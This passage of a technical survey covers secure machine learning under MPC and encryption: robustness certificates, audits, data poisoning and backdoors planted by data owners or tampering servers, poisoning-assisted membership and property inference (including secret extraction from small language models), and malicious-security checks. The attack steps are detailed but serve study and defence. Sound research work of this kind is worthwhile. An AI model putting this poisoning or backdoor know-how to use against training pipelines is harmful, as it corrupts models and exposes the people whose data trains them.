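More exactly, let $p_1$ be the probability that the model gives the most common label to a noisy copy, and $p_2$ the probability for the runner-up. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each entry, the smoothed prediction stays the same for all changes with a length (the square root of the sum of squares) below

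$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such guarantees, describes this form of the guarantee as the best-performing.

The small classifier outputs "yes" 86.6% of the time when noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ is added to the point (1, 1). The formula gives a radius of 0.277, which is exactly the distance from (1, 1) to the boundary. For a neural network, the radius is usually only a lower bound on the true distance.

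The formula holds for any base classifier, including one with rounding and polynomials, as long as the probabilities describe the function the servers actually compute. Activation functions that shrink noise were a weakness for RND, but they could help smoothing, which works best when the model gives the same answer to most of the noisy copies.

#### The cost of many predictions

The server has to estimate $p_1$ from a limited number of copies. If the true probability is $p$, all $n$ copies get the same label with probability $p^n$. To keep the risk of a false guarantee at 0.1%, the server can therefore use a lower bound on $p_1$ of at most $0.001^{1/n}$, even if every copy gets the same label, and this bound limits the radius. The table combines these limits with two prediction times from earlier, 10 milliseconds for the drug-screening system and 4 seconds for BERT-Tiny with homomorphic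 encryption.

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | Time at 10 ms each | Time at 4 s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.1 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1 second | 6.7 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 10 seconds | 1.1 hours |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.7 minutes | 11 hours |

Running the copies in parallel reduces the delay. Under MPC, the copies can share the same rounds of messages, so only the amount of data grows. For 100 copies in the drug-screening system, each server would send about 1.3 gigabytes with the bit method or about 50 megabytes with function secret sharing. With homomorphic encryption, one ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers, so the server can often process several copies together.

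More noise gives a larger radius but makes the copies harder to classify. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) names small radii and lower accuracy on clean inputs as the main limitations of smoothing.

#### Smoothing without seeing the input

*Private and Reliable Neural Network Inference* (Jovanović, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) presents Phoenix, the first system that runs smoothing under homomorphic encryption. The server adds noise to copies of the encrypted input and runs the network on each. It then converts each copy's scores into a vote for one class, counts the votes and runs a statistical test, all without decrypting anything.

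The encryption scheme does not support comparisons, so Jovanović and colleagues designed a polynomial approximation for choosing the highest score. MPC protocols do support comparisons, and the servers can add up shared votes without exchanging messages. The final test can be a single comparison with a fixed number. With 100 copies, for example, a class chosen beforehand needs at least 66 votes for the servers to conclude, with a 0.1% risk of error, that its true probability is above one half.

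The server has to run the smoothing itself because the client might be the attacker, and could use unsuitable settings or ignore the result. Phoenix also returns only a label, which rules out searches for adversarial examples that are guided by scores and makes the model harder to copy. But it assumes a semi-honest server, so a dishonest provider could skip the noise and report a guarantee anyway.

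### Checking robustness on request

A provider can avoid most of the overhead by checking only disputed predictions. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand et al., 2024) describes Arc, a system that does this under MPC. After a prediction, the client gets a short cryptographic receipt that ties the result to the training data, the model and the input. If the client later requests an audit, the parties secret-share the training data, model and input again, and the protocol checks that they match the receipt. This prevents the owner from substituting a more robust model for the audit.

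Arc's robustness audit adapts Phoenix's method. It samples noisy copies of the input, classifies them under MPC and reveals only whether the prediction passed. Lycklama and colleagues tested Arc with three servers on four models, from an income classifier with 3,000 parameters to a BERT model with 85 million. The receipts for each prediction took up 720 bytes. The researchers didn't run audits on BERT with malicious security over a slow network, because this was at the limit of what was feasible.

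Audits of this kind don't protect the client at the time of the prediction. If a car has already misread a stop sign, a later check doesn't help. Audits are more useful for reversible decisions, such as a loan refusal.

#### Certificates without random samples

Other methods calculate a guarantee directly from the weights, without sampling. *Robust Privacy* (2026) calls these deterministic methods and contrasts them with smoothing, which has a small chance of giving a false guarantee. The simplest version tracks the range of values that each part of the network could take. If both inputs to the small classifier lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the score is at least 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 1.1 = 0.5, so the answer is always "yes".

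*Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) adapts a more precise version to MPC. Its system, SecureCROWN, lets a model owner and a data owner calculate the guarantee together and learn only the result. For each ReLU, the calculation needs a straight line that stays above the function for all its possible inputs, from $l$ to $u$. Without MPC, the program chooses this line by checking whether the range is entirely positive, is entirely negative or spans zero. Under MPC, the parties must not learn which case applies.

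SecureCROWN replaces such choices with arithmetic that is the same in every case. For example, the slope of the upper line can be

$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(u) - \text{ReLU}(l)}{u - l},$$

which is 1 for a positive range, 0 for a negative one and $u/(u-l)$ for a range that includes zero. The results matched those of the ordinary method, and the calculation took between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the model and the network connection.

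A certificate identifies predictions that a small change could alter, so that a person can review them, but it doesn't make the model more robust. SecureCROWN also assumes semi-honest parties, so a dishonest owner could submit one set of weights for certification and use another for predictions. In *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*, Han (2025) proposes letting the owner prove the guarantee cryptographically without revealing the weights. A client would still need a receipt like Arc's, or a similar proof for each prediction, to know that its answer came from the certified model.

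## Poisoned data supplied by participants in secure training

An attacker who takes part in training can add mistakes to the model instead of searching for existing ones. A data owner can plant a backdoor just by changing some of its records before sharing them.

### How a poisoned record gets into the model

Suppose 20 data owners train a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. One of them wants the model to classify every 1 with a white pixel in the top left corner as a 7. That owner takes an image of a 1, changes the corner pixel from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and labels the image as a 7.

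The owner then splits the record into shares like any other record, and no server's share reveals whether the corner pixel is black or white.

Next, the servers train the model on the shares. A simple model for this task, logistic regression, gives each pixel a weight, adds up the weighted pixels and converts the total into a probability $p$ that the image shows a 7. After each record, training adjusts the weight of pixel $j$ by the rule

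$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta\,(y - p)\,x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the value of the pixel, $y$ is 1 for a 7 and 0 for a 1, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. In ordinary MNIST digits the corner pixel is black, so $x_j$ is 0 and honest records never change its weight. Each poisoned record raises the weight, and nothing in the other 19 owners' data lowers it again.

Suppose the model gives a typical image of a 1 a total of −6, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.2% that it is a 7. The white pixel changes the answer to 7 once its weight exceeds 6, which takes about 70 poisoned records with a learning rate of 0.1 and the other weights held fixed. The model's answers for images without the white pixel stay the same.

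Poisoning the data doesn't break the protocol, because the owner may submit any dataset in the right format and the servers still run the agreed algorithm on it. A maliciously secure protocol wouldn't detect the poisoning, since it checks that the servers used the values the owner supplied, and they did. The servers could also check that every pixel lies between 0 and 1, but a white pixel would pass.

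### Why nobody can inspect the pooled data

If the owners sent their records unencrypted to one company, an employee might notice a batch of 1s labelled as 7s. The company could also run software to look for records whose effect on the model differs from that of the rest. Under MPC, the servers hold only shares, so nobody can browse the data. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) argue in *UTrace* that secure training therefore makes poisoning a greater risk.

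The servers could run a check on the shares, but someone has to learn the result, which can itself reveal private information. Rose and colleagues chose not to report scores for individual records because they could help an attacker work out whether a particular record is in an owner's dataset. After the model makes a suspicious mistake, their system ranks the owners by how likely they are to have caused it.

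Inspection often fails even when it is possible. Hayes and Ohrimenko assumed a trusted server that can read everything, and tried three simple checks for contaminated data:

- **Precision for each label.** The model was noticeably less precise on the attacked label when the attacker had contaminated 10% of the training set. The difference faded with fewer contaminated records, and with 20 labels the figures varied too much to be useful.
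- **Differences between parties.** A statistical test could not distinguish the attacker's data from honest data when the attacker had changed 1% of its records. It could above 5%, but honest parties with different kinds of customers would also look suspicious.
- **Leaving one party out.** They trained a model on all parties but one and tested it on the remaining party's data. With about 1% to 8% of records contaminated, the model did about equally well on the attacker's data and on honest data.

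MPC therefore takes away a safeguard that was already weak against careful attackers, although it might have caught careless ones.

### Attacks on models trained under MPC

In 2022, Chaudhari and colleagues tested poisoning in four MPC settings, each allowing for one corrupt server. They used two and three servers with semi-honest security, and three and four servers with malicious security.

The first experiment used logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s, with the data split among 20 owners. One owner added 100 poisoned images, each with a white pixel in the corner. The model then classified all 100 of the attacker's target images as 7s. Accuracy on clean images was about 98.98% and stayed there even when 10 owners supplied poisoned data. The results were similar in all four settings.

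Chaudhari and colleagues also tried targeted attacks, which need no trigger. The attacker chooses 100 specific images and adds them to the training data with the wrong label. With one poisoned owner and three semi-honest servers, this worked on 98% of images that were easy to classify and 94% of hard ones. They had expected the reverse, since a model classifies hard images with less confidence. Overall accuracy fell by about 10% when the targets were easy images and 5% when they were hard, so the owners would be more likely to notice these attacks than the backdoor, provided they knew what accuracy to expect.

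The second task was Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes in ten classes. Ten owners trained a neural network with three hidden layers, and one of them planted a backdoor that made the network classify T-shirts as trousers. The table compares two of the protocols.

| | Three servers, semi-honest security | Four servers, malicious security |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success | 100% | 100% |
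| Targeted attack, easy images | 100% | 100% |
| Targeted attack, hard images | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with the backdoor | 84.07% | 84.12% |
| Accuracy with the targeted attack | 82.27% | 82.34% |
| Time for each pass through the data | 565 seconds | 1,392 seconds |
| Data sent in each pass | 155 GB | 280 GB |

The maliciously secure protocol took about two and a half times as long as the semi-honest one, and the attacks worked just as well. Its extra checks detect a server that tampers with the computation, but not a data owner who supplies poisoned data. The two protocols also differ in the number of servers, but the digit experiments tested semi-honest and malicious security with three servers each, and the backdoor worked about equally well in both.

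Malicious security helps against dishonest servers. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* showed in 2025 that such servers can corrupt training under weaker protocols. To defend against data owners who supply poisoned data, Chaudhari and colleagues proposed changing the servers' computation so that it combines models the owners train separately.

### What a poisoner needs to know

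Secrecy might also hamper the poisoner, because a dishonest owner under MPC can't see the other owners' records or watch the model develop. The owner submits its data once, whereas participants in federated learning receive the current model in every round and can adjust their attack.

But the attacks on the digit classifier needed very little information. To plant the backdoor, the attacker had to know only the task and the data format, and it chose the trigger itself. For the targeted attacks, it needed the target images and its own model to rank them by difficulty. Hayes and Ohrimenko's attack doesn't require knowledge of the other parties' data either.

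Secrecy does rule out attacks that use the other owners' actual records to find the most damaging poison. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) proved that an attacker who sees the clean training data can be much stronger than one who knows only the distribution it comes from. They named MPC as a setting where the weaker attacker is realistic.

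They studied Lasso, a method that picks out the few features that matter from a large number. Given a table of features $X$ and outcomes $Y$, it finds the weights

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\|Y - X\theta\|_2^2 + \frac{2\lambda}{n}\|\theta\|_1.$$

The first term measures the prediction error over $n$ records. The second penalises large weights and so pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. The attacker succeeds if it changes which features have non-zero weights.

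Suppose a study looks for genes linked to a disease among 10,000 candidates. By chance, one irrelevant gene's correlation with the disease in this sample is just below the threshold for selection, and adding five invented patients would push it over. An attacker who can read the data can find this gene, while one who knows only the distribution has to guess, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the right one. Either attacker would invent patients who have the disease and a high value for the chosen gene.

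Deng and colleagues proved that for any number of poisoned records and any two probabilities, say 1% and 99%, there is a Lasso problem on which an attacker who sees the data succeeds at least 99% of the time, while no attacker without the data succeeds more than 1% of the time. The theorem does not show that such problems are common.

The experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in real data. In two medical datasets with fewer than 200 patients and thousands of genes each, an attacker who saw half of the records couldn't identify the most vulnerable gene. On MNIST, partial knowledge helped the attacker much more. A dishonest data owner in secure training is in a similar position, because it can read only its own records.

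This protection helps mainly when the attacker doesn't care which feature it promotes. A drug company that wants to implicate a particular gene already knows its target, although it may need to invent more patients. Someone planting a backdoor also already knows the target.

The protection also depends on when participants must commit to their contributions. *EByFTVeS* (2025) examines distributed training in which participants share gradients instead of records. In many existing schemes, a dishonest participant can wait for the others' gradients, then use them to compute a harmful one and commit to it. A data owner that secret-shares a fixed dataset before training starts can't do this.

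### A false link planted by one party

Hayes and Ohrimenko explain why a party might plant a false link between an attribute and a label. In their example, a bank makes rejected mortgage applications in its data seem to come mostly from one group. Other banks that use the joint model then reject applicants from this group, and the dishonest bank gains them as customers.

They also tested census data, where the attacker linked the race attribute "Black" to a low level of education. The model assigned 0% of people with this attribute to the lowest level when trained on clean data, and 22% when 5% of the training records were contaminated. In the newsgroup data, the attacker linked the word "BMW" to baseball, which raised the share of posts containing "BMW" that the model classified as baseball from 0% to 38%.

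#### Training the model to hide who supplied the data

Their defence uses the fact that the false link appears in only one party's data. While the main model $f$ learns to predict labels, a second model $g$ looks at $f$'s output for each record and tries to guess which party supplied it. Training rewards $f$ for predicting the label correctly and for making $g$ fail:

$$\min_f \max_g \; \big(c\,L_g - L_f\big).$$

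Here $L_f$ is high when $f$ predicts the right labels, $L_g$ is high when $g$ identifies the right parties, and $c$ sets the balance between the two aims. Hayes and Ohrimenko used $c = 3$. If $f$ learned that "computer" means baseball, its output on contaminated posts would reveal the attacker, so training discourages $f$ from learning that link. They call this adversarial training, but it doesn't involve adversarial examples.

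If a model $f$ predicts as well as possible and its output reveals nothing about which party supplied the data, then its predictions are provably also independent of the contamination. Such a model may not exist, and even if it does, training may not find it. In the census experiments, the defence reduced the effect of the contamination to about the level of a model trained on one honest party's data. It still reduced the effect when the attacker controlled seven of the ten parties.

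The defence lowered accuracy only slightly, from 71.5% to 70.9%, when the census data was divided by occupation so that nine parties had legitimately different data. With the defence, a model that tried to guess the party from the predictions was right 19.3% of the time, down from 64.2% without it. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

The defence can't distinguish a false link from a true pattern that appears in only one party's data. If one hospital treats a disease that is rare elsewhere, its records also stand out, and the defence pushes the model to ignore them too. Hayes and Ohrimenko trained their models without MPC. Under MPC, the servers would have to train the second model on secret shares as well.

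### How poisoning exposes other owners' data

MPC guarantees that nobody learns more about an owner's data than the agreed output reveals. Poisoning can increase how much the output reveals. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed this for membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the model predicts how patients respond to a cancer treatment, for example, an attacker who finds that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person had cancer.

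The idea is easiest to see in a classifier that gives each input the majority label of its three nearest training records. Suppose the attacker knows a patient's record and wants to know whether another hospital supplied it. It adds two copies of the record, one with the correct label and one with the wrong label, and a third, almost identical record with the wrong label. Then it asks the model about the patient:

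- If the other hospital supplied the record, the three nearest records are exact copies. Two have the correct label, so the model answers correctly.
- If it didn't, the three nearest are the attacker's own records. Two have the wrong label, so the model answers incorrectly.

The model's answer reveals the patient's membership with certainty, as long as no other training record is equally close.

Mislabelled copies also help an attacker against neural networks, though the effect is less clear-cut. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, models trained without poisoning were at least 99.98% confident that a photo showed a ship, whether or not they had trained on that photo. After the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% in models trained on the original photo, and between 0% and 2.4% in the others. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that the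 original was in the training data. The copies had made the photo an exception that a model could learn to label correctly only from the original.

The table shows how many true cases the attacker identified when it was wrong about only 0.1% of the others.

| What the attacker wants to know | Poisoned data | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a chosen photo was in the training data (CIFAR-10) | 8 copies | 7% | 59% |
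| The same, for the photos that were hardest to identify | 4 copies | 0.1% | 43% |
| Which photos the other of two parties supplied | Half of the training data | 9% | 16% |
| Whether a person in census data is a woman | 16 records | 1% | 30% |

In the two-party experiment, the attacker gave all its photos the same label, which made the other party's photos stand out. The attacker didn't have to choose a victim in advance.

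They also hid six-digit secrets in the training text of small language models. An attacker who could choose the text before the secret and add 64 poisoned passages guessed half of the secrets within 230 tries each, compared with 9,018 without poisoning.

Tramèr and colleagues trained their models without MPC, but the attacks should carry over, because a secure protocol computes the same function apart from small rounding errors. A dishonest owner can choose its data so that the output reveals more about the other owners' data. Poisoning can therefore breach confidentiality even though the protocol's security proof remains valid and no one sees a message or share they shouldn't.

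Capping each record's loss during training limits how strongly a single record can affect the model. In testing, this removed most of the benefit of the mislabelled copies but had no effect on the attack with two parties. Differential privacy would provide a guarantee for individual records.

#### Revealing facts about a whole dataset

The neural network attacks rely on the model's confidence scores, so a protocol that reveals only the top label would make them harder. But Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar designed an attack that needs only predicted labels (*Property Inference from Poisoning*, 2021). It reveals a statistic about the other owners' data, such as the share of a company's emails that are negative in tone. A high share could indicate that business is going badly.

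Suppose several companies train a joint spam filter on 1,000 emails. An attacker supplies 100 of them, all negative in tone and all marked as spam. Of the honest negative emails, 35% are spam, but the filter can't tell which, so it gives every negative email the majority label. Without the poisoned emails, that label would be "not spam". The table shows the effect of including them.

| Share of honest emails that are negative | Honest negative emails | Spam among all negative emails | Filter's answer |
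|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 195 of 370 (53%) | Spam |
| 70% | 630 | 321 of 730 (44%) | Not spam |

The attacker submits a negative email and learns from the answer which case is true. In general, if the attacker supplies a fraction $p$ of the training data, a fraction $t$ of the honest records have the property, and a fraction $q$ of those have the attacker's label, the share after poisoning is

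$$\frac{p + t(1-p)\,q}{p + t(1-p)}.$$

The attacker looks for inputs where this share is above one half for one value of $t$ and below it for the other.

Chase and colleagues tested the attack on census records and on emails from the energy company Enron. With 9% to 10% of the data poisoned, the attacker could tell whether the share of records with the property was high or low more than 90% of the time. This worked even for a random attribute unrelated to the task. An earlier attack, which had full access to the weights but used no poisoning, did barely better than chance on that attribute. *SNAP* (2022) also considers attackers trying to estimate the exact share or find out whether any record has the property.

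Ordinary differential privacy gives no guarantee against this attack, because it protects individual records and the attacker wants a fact about the whole dataset. The attacker also doesn't need to be an unusually large participant, since each of ten equal contributors supplies 10% of the data.

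## Servers that tamper with secure training

A data owner can poison a model under any protocol, because the servers train on whatever data the owner submits. A dishonest server can alter the computation instead, and whether this succeeds depends on the protocol.

### Additive errors

In a semi-honest protocol, the servers multiply shared values without checking each other's work. In the earlier example of a Beaver triple, they multiplied $x = 4$ by $y = 5$ using $a = 7$, $b = 2$ and $c = 14$, and revealed $d = -3$ and $e = 3$. Server B could cheat at two points:

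- It could add 1 to its share of the product. The shares would then add up to 21 instead of 20.
- It could add 1 to its share of $d$ before revealing it. Both servers would then use $d = -2$ and get 14 − 4 + 21 − 6 = 25, which is (4 + 1) × 5.

Either way, server B adds 1 to a number it can't see, the product in one case and $x$ in the other. *Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks with Applications to Secure Computation* (Genkin, Ishai and colleagues, 2014) showed that in many simple semi-honest protocols, anything a cheating party does has the same effect as adding fixed numbers, chosen blindly, to values in the computation.

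The server chooses the number without seeing the secret data, but the effect can still depend on that data. Adding 1 to $x$ raised the product by 5 because $y$ was 5.

The server also knows which multiplication it is working on, because the training algorithm is public. In the classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, each record changes the weight of pixel $j$ by $\eta\,(y - p)\,x_j$. For the corner pixel, which is black in all honest images, this change is always 0. If server B adds 1 to $(y-p)\,x_j$ for each record and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, the weight passes 6 after 61 records. The classifier then labels a typical 1 with a white corner as a 7. Server B could get the same effect by adding 61 once. It needs no poisoned records to plant this backdoor, whereas a dishonest data owner needed about 70.

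### A one-pixel backdoor

Escudero, Jagielski and colleagues carried out an attack much like this in *Adversarial Attacks and Countermeasures on Private Training in MPC* (2020). Their model was a support vector machine, a linear classifier that tries to leave a wide gap between two classes. It learned to tell handwritten 0s from 1s while the attacker added a single-pixel trigger to the gradient. The backdoor worked 99.8% of the time, compared with 1.9% for a model trained without tampering. Accuracy on ordinary images was 99.9% with the backdoor and 99.1% without it, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

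The backdoor also worked every time on CIFAR-10 photos, but that result means little because the untampered model was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing between two equally common classes.

The attack relies on a pixel that hardly varies in the training data, because changing its weight has almost no effect on ordinary images. Escudero and colleagues suggested removing such pixels with principal component analysis, which re-expresses the data along the directions in which it varies most. They were still looking for an efficient way to do this under MPC.

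They also thought that a cheating server would find it much harder to break privacy than correctness. If so, the servers could train with an efficient semi-honest protocol and use a maliciously secure one only to test the finished model on known examples. This test would detect a ruined model but not a well-made backdoor.

### Planting a backdoor in hidden weights

*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (May 2025), by the same four researchers, Jagielski, Escudero, Rachuri and Scholl, describes attacks on a wider range of models and also on privacy.

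To plant a backdoor in an arbitrary model, a server would like to add the gradient that poisoned records would have produced. That gradient depends on the current weights, which the server can't see. Jagielski and colleagues get around the problem with a method they call parameter transfer:

1. The attacker trains a reference model on its own data.
2. It computes the gradient that poisoned records produce on the reference model.
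3. It adds this gradient to the hidden model's gradient during secure training, using additive errors.

This works for linear models because training on similar data leads to similar weights, but neural networks can give the same outputs with very different weights. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change the network's outputs, but a gradient meant for one of them would then be applied to the other.

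For networks with two layers, the attacker instead takes over a single neuron, whatever its weights were before. It adds

$$\delta - c\,\mu$$

to the neuron's incoming weights, where $\delta$ points in the direction of the trigger, $\mu$ is an average of ordinary inputs and $c$ sets the balance between them. It also adds a large number to the weight that connects the neuron to the class it wants.

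Suppose an image has only two pixels, a corner pixel that is normally 0 and another that is normally 0.5. With $\delta = (20, 0)$, $\mu = (0, 0.5)$ and $c = 10$, the attacker adds (20, −5) to the neuron's weights. On an ordinary image, this contributes −2.5 to the neuron's total, so the ReLU usually outputs 0 and the neuron has no effect. If the corner pixel is white (1), the contribution is 17.5, and the neuron pushes the answer to the attacker's class. The added values have to be large enough to outweigh the original weights, which the attacker doesn't know.

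Jagielski and colleagues tested both methods on Fashion-MNIST, Texas hospital records and shopping records. The attack was meant to make the model give any input from one class the label of another class when the input's first feature was set to 1. The results are averages over 10 runs.

| Data | Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear | 84% | 83% | 99.96% |
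| Hospital records | Linear | 61% | 61% | 100% |
| Shopping records | Linear | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two-layer network | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Hospital records | Two-layer network | 58% | 57% | 100% |
| Shopping records | Two-layer network | 55% | 51% | 100% |

Without the attack, the trigger produced the wrong label at most 1% of the time. Parameter transfer also made linear models misclassify five chosen test examples every time on all three datasets. Neither use of parameter transfer lowered average accuracy by more than 2.3 percentage points.

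### Using errors to strengthen a record

The server can also add its error before a multiplication, so that the error's effect depends on the secret data. In the digit classifier, suppose the model gives a record labelled 7 a probability $p$ of 0.5 of being a 7. The record then changes each weight in proportion to $(1 - 0.5)\,x_j$. If the server subtracts 5 from $p$, the factor rises from 0.5 to 5.5, and the record changes each weight eleven times as much. The server can do this without learning $x_j$, because the protocol multiplies the error by $x_j$.

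A server can tamper with training to help a dishonest data owner. Jagielski and colleagues chose five test examples per run and added 2 to 10 mislabelled records for each. They deliberately used too little poison for a strong attack, then let the server amplify its effect.

| Data and model | Success with poisoned data alone | Success with a server's help | Change in accuracy from the server's help |
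|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, linear | 4% | 72% | 84% to 83% |
| Hospital records, linear | 8% | 100% | 60% to 60% |
| Shopping records, linear | 0% | 72% | 70% to 69% |
| Fashion-MNIST, network | 36% | 52% | 86% to 75% |
| Hospital records, network | 28% | 94% | 58% to 56% |
| Shopping records, network | 36% | 90% | 54% to 41% |

On linear models, the extra success came with almost no loss of accuracy. On two of the three neural networks, accuracy fell by more than 10 points, a drop the owners would probably notice. The same method worked poorly for backdoors, because they required more poisoned records and amplifying all of them made the models inaccurate.

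#### Finding out who was in the training data

Strengthening a record also makes it easier to detect in the finished model. The server pushes the record hard towards a fixed class, usually the wrong one, so the model has to memorise it as an exception. Much the same happens when a dishonest owner adds mislabelled copies of a record. The attacker later queries the model about a person and compares the answer with those of models it trained itself. An unusually strong preference for the fixed class suggests that the person's record was in the training data.

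For a linear model trained on the hospital records, tampering raised the share of members the attacker identified from 3.0% to 76.0%, when it wrongly named only 0.1% of the non-members. For the two-layer network on the same data, the share rose from 0.8% to 46.6%. For the Fashion-MNIST network, it rose only from 0.2% to 2.3%. Tampering also reduced accuracy by up to 2 points for models trained on Fashion-MNIST and by about 8 points for the network trained on shopping records.

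To expose a particular person, the server has to know when that person's record is used in training. Otherwise, it can expose only the records it happens to strengthen.

Still, the results undermine the earlier hope that semi-honest protocols would protect privacy almost as well as maliciously secure ones. The server makes the agreed output reveal more than it should, without breaking any encryption or reading another server's shares. The security definition for malicious parties rules this out, but the semi-honest definition only covers parties that follow the protocol.

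#### Attacks that ruin the model

A server can recover a training image almost exactly if it doesn't need to hide the attack. In a linear model, a record's gradient is a multiple of the record itself. Jagielski and colleagues amplified one image in the last batch by a factor of 10,000, so that its gradient overwhelmed the model's learned weights. Anyone who saw the final weights could then rescale them to recover the image. The pixels in the recovered Fashion-MNIST images were off by an average of 1.7% of their range for the linear model and 3.6% for the neural network.

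The attack reduced the model's accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing with ten classes. The accuracy test that Escudero and colleagues proposed would catch this attack if the servers ran the test before releasing the weights.

Jagielski and colleagues also tried to make a model less accurate for one participant's population. Five simulated parties each supplied 1,000 census records from a different US state, and the attacker targeted California. When the attacker strengthened the Californian records towards one class, a network's accuracy fell by 7.2 points for California and 2.7 points for the other states. When it instead cancelled the influence of California's records, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for California and 2.9 points for the other states, so California was hardly more affected than the rest. Both versions require the server to know which records came from California.

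### How far the experiments go

Jagielski and colleagues tested their attacks on a simulation of an MPC protocol, not a running one. The simulation ran on an ordinary graphics card and used real numbers instead of whole numbers with a modulus. It included the approximations that MPC uses for functions such as softmax, and it allowed only errors that a cheating server could introduce. Rounding in a real protocol probably wouldn't stop the attacks, because the errors they add are far larger than a rounding step, but overflow could interfere with them when the errors are very large.

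For the hospital and shopping data, the attacker also had 20,000 records of its own, as many as the whole clean training set. A server without similar data would find it harder to train a good reference model, but it could still attack a pixel that is always black.

The models were small, and some were not very accurate even before the attack. Parameter transfer doesn't work on neural networks trained from scratch, and the attack on a single neuron was tested only on networks with two layers. A large modern network has many more layers between the neuron and the answer, and each could weaken or distort the backdoor. The experiments show that semi-honest training is unsafe against a cheating server in some realistic tasks, but they don't show how easily a server could plant a backdoor in a large model.

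### Whether reputation is enough

The usual defence of semi-honest protocols, that a company running a server would risk its reputation by cheating, works only if the company expects to be caught. A tampered share looks as random as an honest one, so the other servers don't detect the tampering during training. The trained model has normal accuracy and misbehaves only on inputs that contain the backdoor's trigger. If the model's owners eventually find the backdoor, they may reasonably suspect a data owner, because poisoned data could have had the same effect.

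Reputation also doesn't deter everyone who might control a server. A hacker who breaks into a respectable company's server, or an employee acting alone, can add the same errors. Reputation is a stronger deterrent against attacks that ruin the model, since they are obvious, but even then the other parties may not know which server was responsible.

### How malicious security detects the errors

A common method is to do each multiplication twice, once on the real values and once on values multiplied by a secret random number $r$. The servers hold $r$ only as shares, so none of them knows it. For every value $x$ they also hold shares of $rx$. When they multiply $x$ by $y$, they compute both

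$$z = xy \quad\text{and}\quad z' = (rx)\,y,$$

and $z'$ should equal $rz$.

Suppose a cheating server adds $u$ to $z$ and $v$ to $z'$. The difference that the servers check is then

$$r(xy + u) - (rxy + v) = ru - v.$$

This is zero only if $v = ru$, and the server can't calculate $ru$ without knowing $r$.

With arithmetic modulo 101 and $r = 37$, multiplying 4 by 5 gives $z = 20$ and $z' = 740$, which reduces to 33. If server B changes $z$ to 21, it must add exactly 37 to $z'$ to pass the check. Its chance of guessing 37 is 1 in 101. With a 61-bit prime modulus, the chance of guessing correctly is less than one in a quintillion.

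The servers can check all the multiplications at once by combining the differences with random coefficients and testing whether the total is zero. This test reveals nothing about the values if everyone was honest. If the total isn't zero, the honest servers stop before they release the model.

The check is weaker with a modulus such as 2<sup>64</sup>. If a server adds 2<sup>63</sup> to $z$ and nothing to $z'$, the error multiplied by $r$ is 0 modulo 2<sup>64</sup> whenever $r$ is even, so the change would go undetected half the time. Protocols with this kind of modulus therefore do the check with additional bits.

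A dishonest server can still keep triggering the check so that training never finishes, unless the protocol guarantees output delivery.

### What the checks cost

In theory, malicious security can add little overhead when most of the servers are honest. In 2015, *Efficient Multi-Party Computation* described large efficiency gaps between the best semi-honest and malicious protocols. *Two-Thirds Honest-Majority MPC for Malicious Adversaries at Almost the Cost of Semi-Honest* (Furukawa and Lindell, 2019) then brought malicious security close to semi-honest efficiency when more than two-thirds of the parties are honest. With a simple honest majority, the protocol in *Malicious Security Comes Free in Honest-Majority MPC* (Goyal and Song, 2022) provides security with abort and is as efficient per operation as the best semi-honest protocol.

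The difference is larger in actual training systems. Chaudhari and colleagues measured one pass through the training data on a local network for the classifier that distinguishes 1s from 7s. Every measurement allowed for one corrupt server.

| Servers | Security | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Semi-honest | 151.84 seconds | 65.64 GB |
| Three | Semi-honest | 2.63 seconds | 0.35 GB |
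| Three | Malicious | 32.54 seconds | 2.32 GB |
| Four | Malicious | 5.28 seconds | 0.66 GB |

With three servers, malicious security took about 12 times as long as semi-honest security and sent nearly 7 times as much data. The two protocols come from different research groups, so the checks for tampering may not account for the whole difference. Adding a fourth server reduced the time to about twice that of the semi-honest version. Training with malicious security on three servers was almost five times as fast as training with semi-honest security on two, so the number of honest servers can affect speed more than the type of security does.

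Training usually takes at least 10 passes over the data. For this small classifier, 10 passes would take about 26 seconds with three semi-honest servers, 53 seconds with four servers and malicious security, or 5.4 minutes with three servers and malicious security. For the clothing classifier with three hidden layers, 10 passes would take about 1.6 hours with three semi-honest servers and 3.9 hours with four servers and malicious security.

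More recent work still finds high overhead when there are only two parties, because neither can rely on an honest majority. *SecDVA* (2026), a paper on markets for training data, describes complete training and evaluation under maliciously secure two-party computation as impractical for large models, because matrix multiplications, activation functions and weight updates all become much slower.

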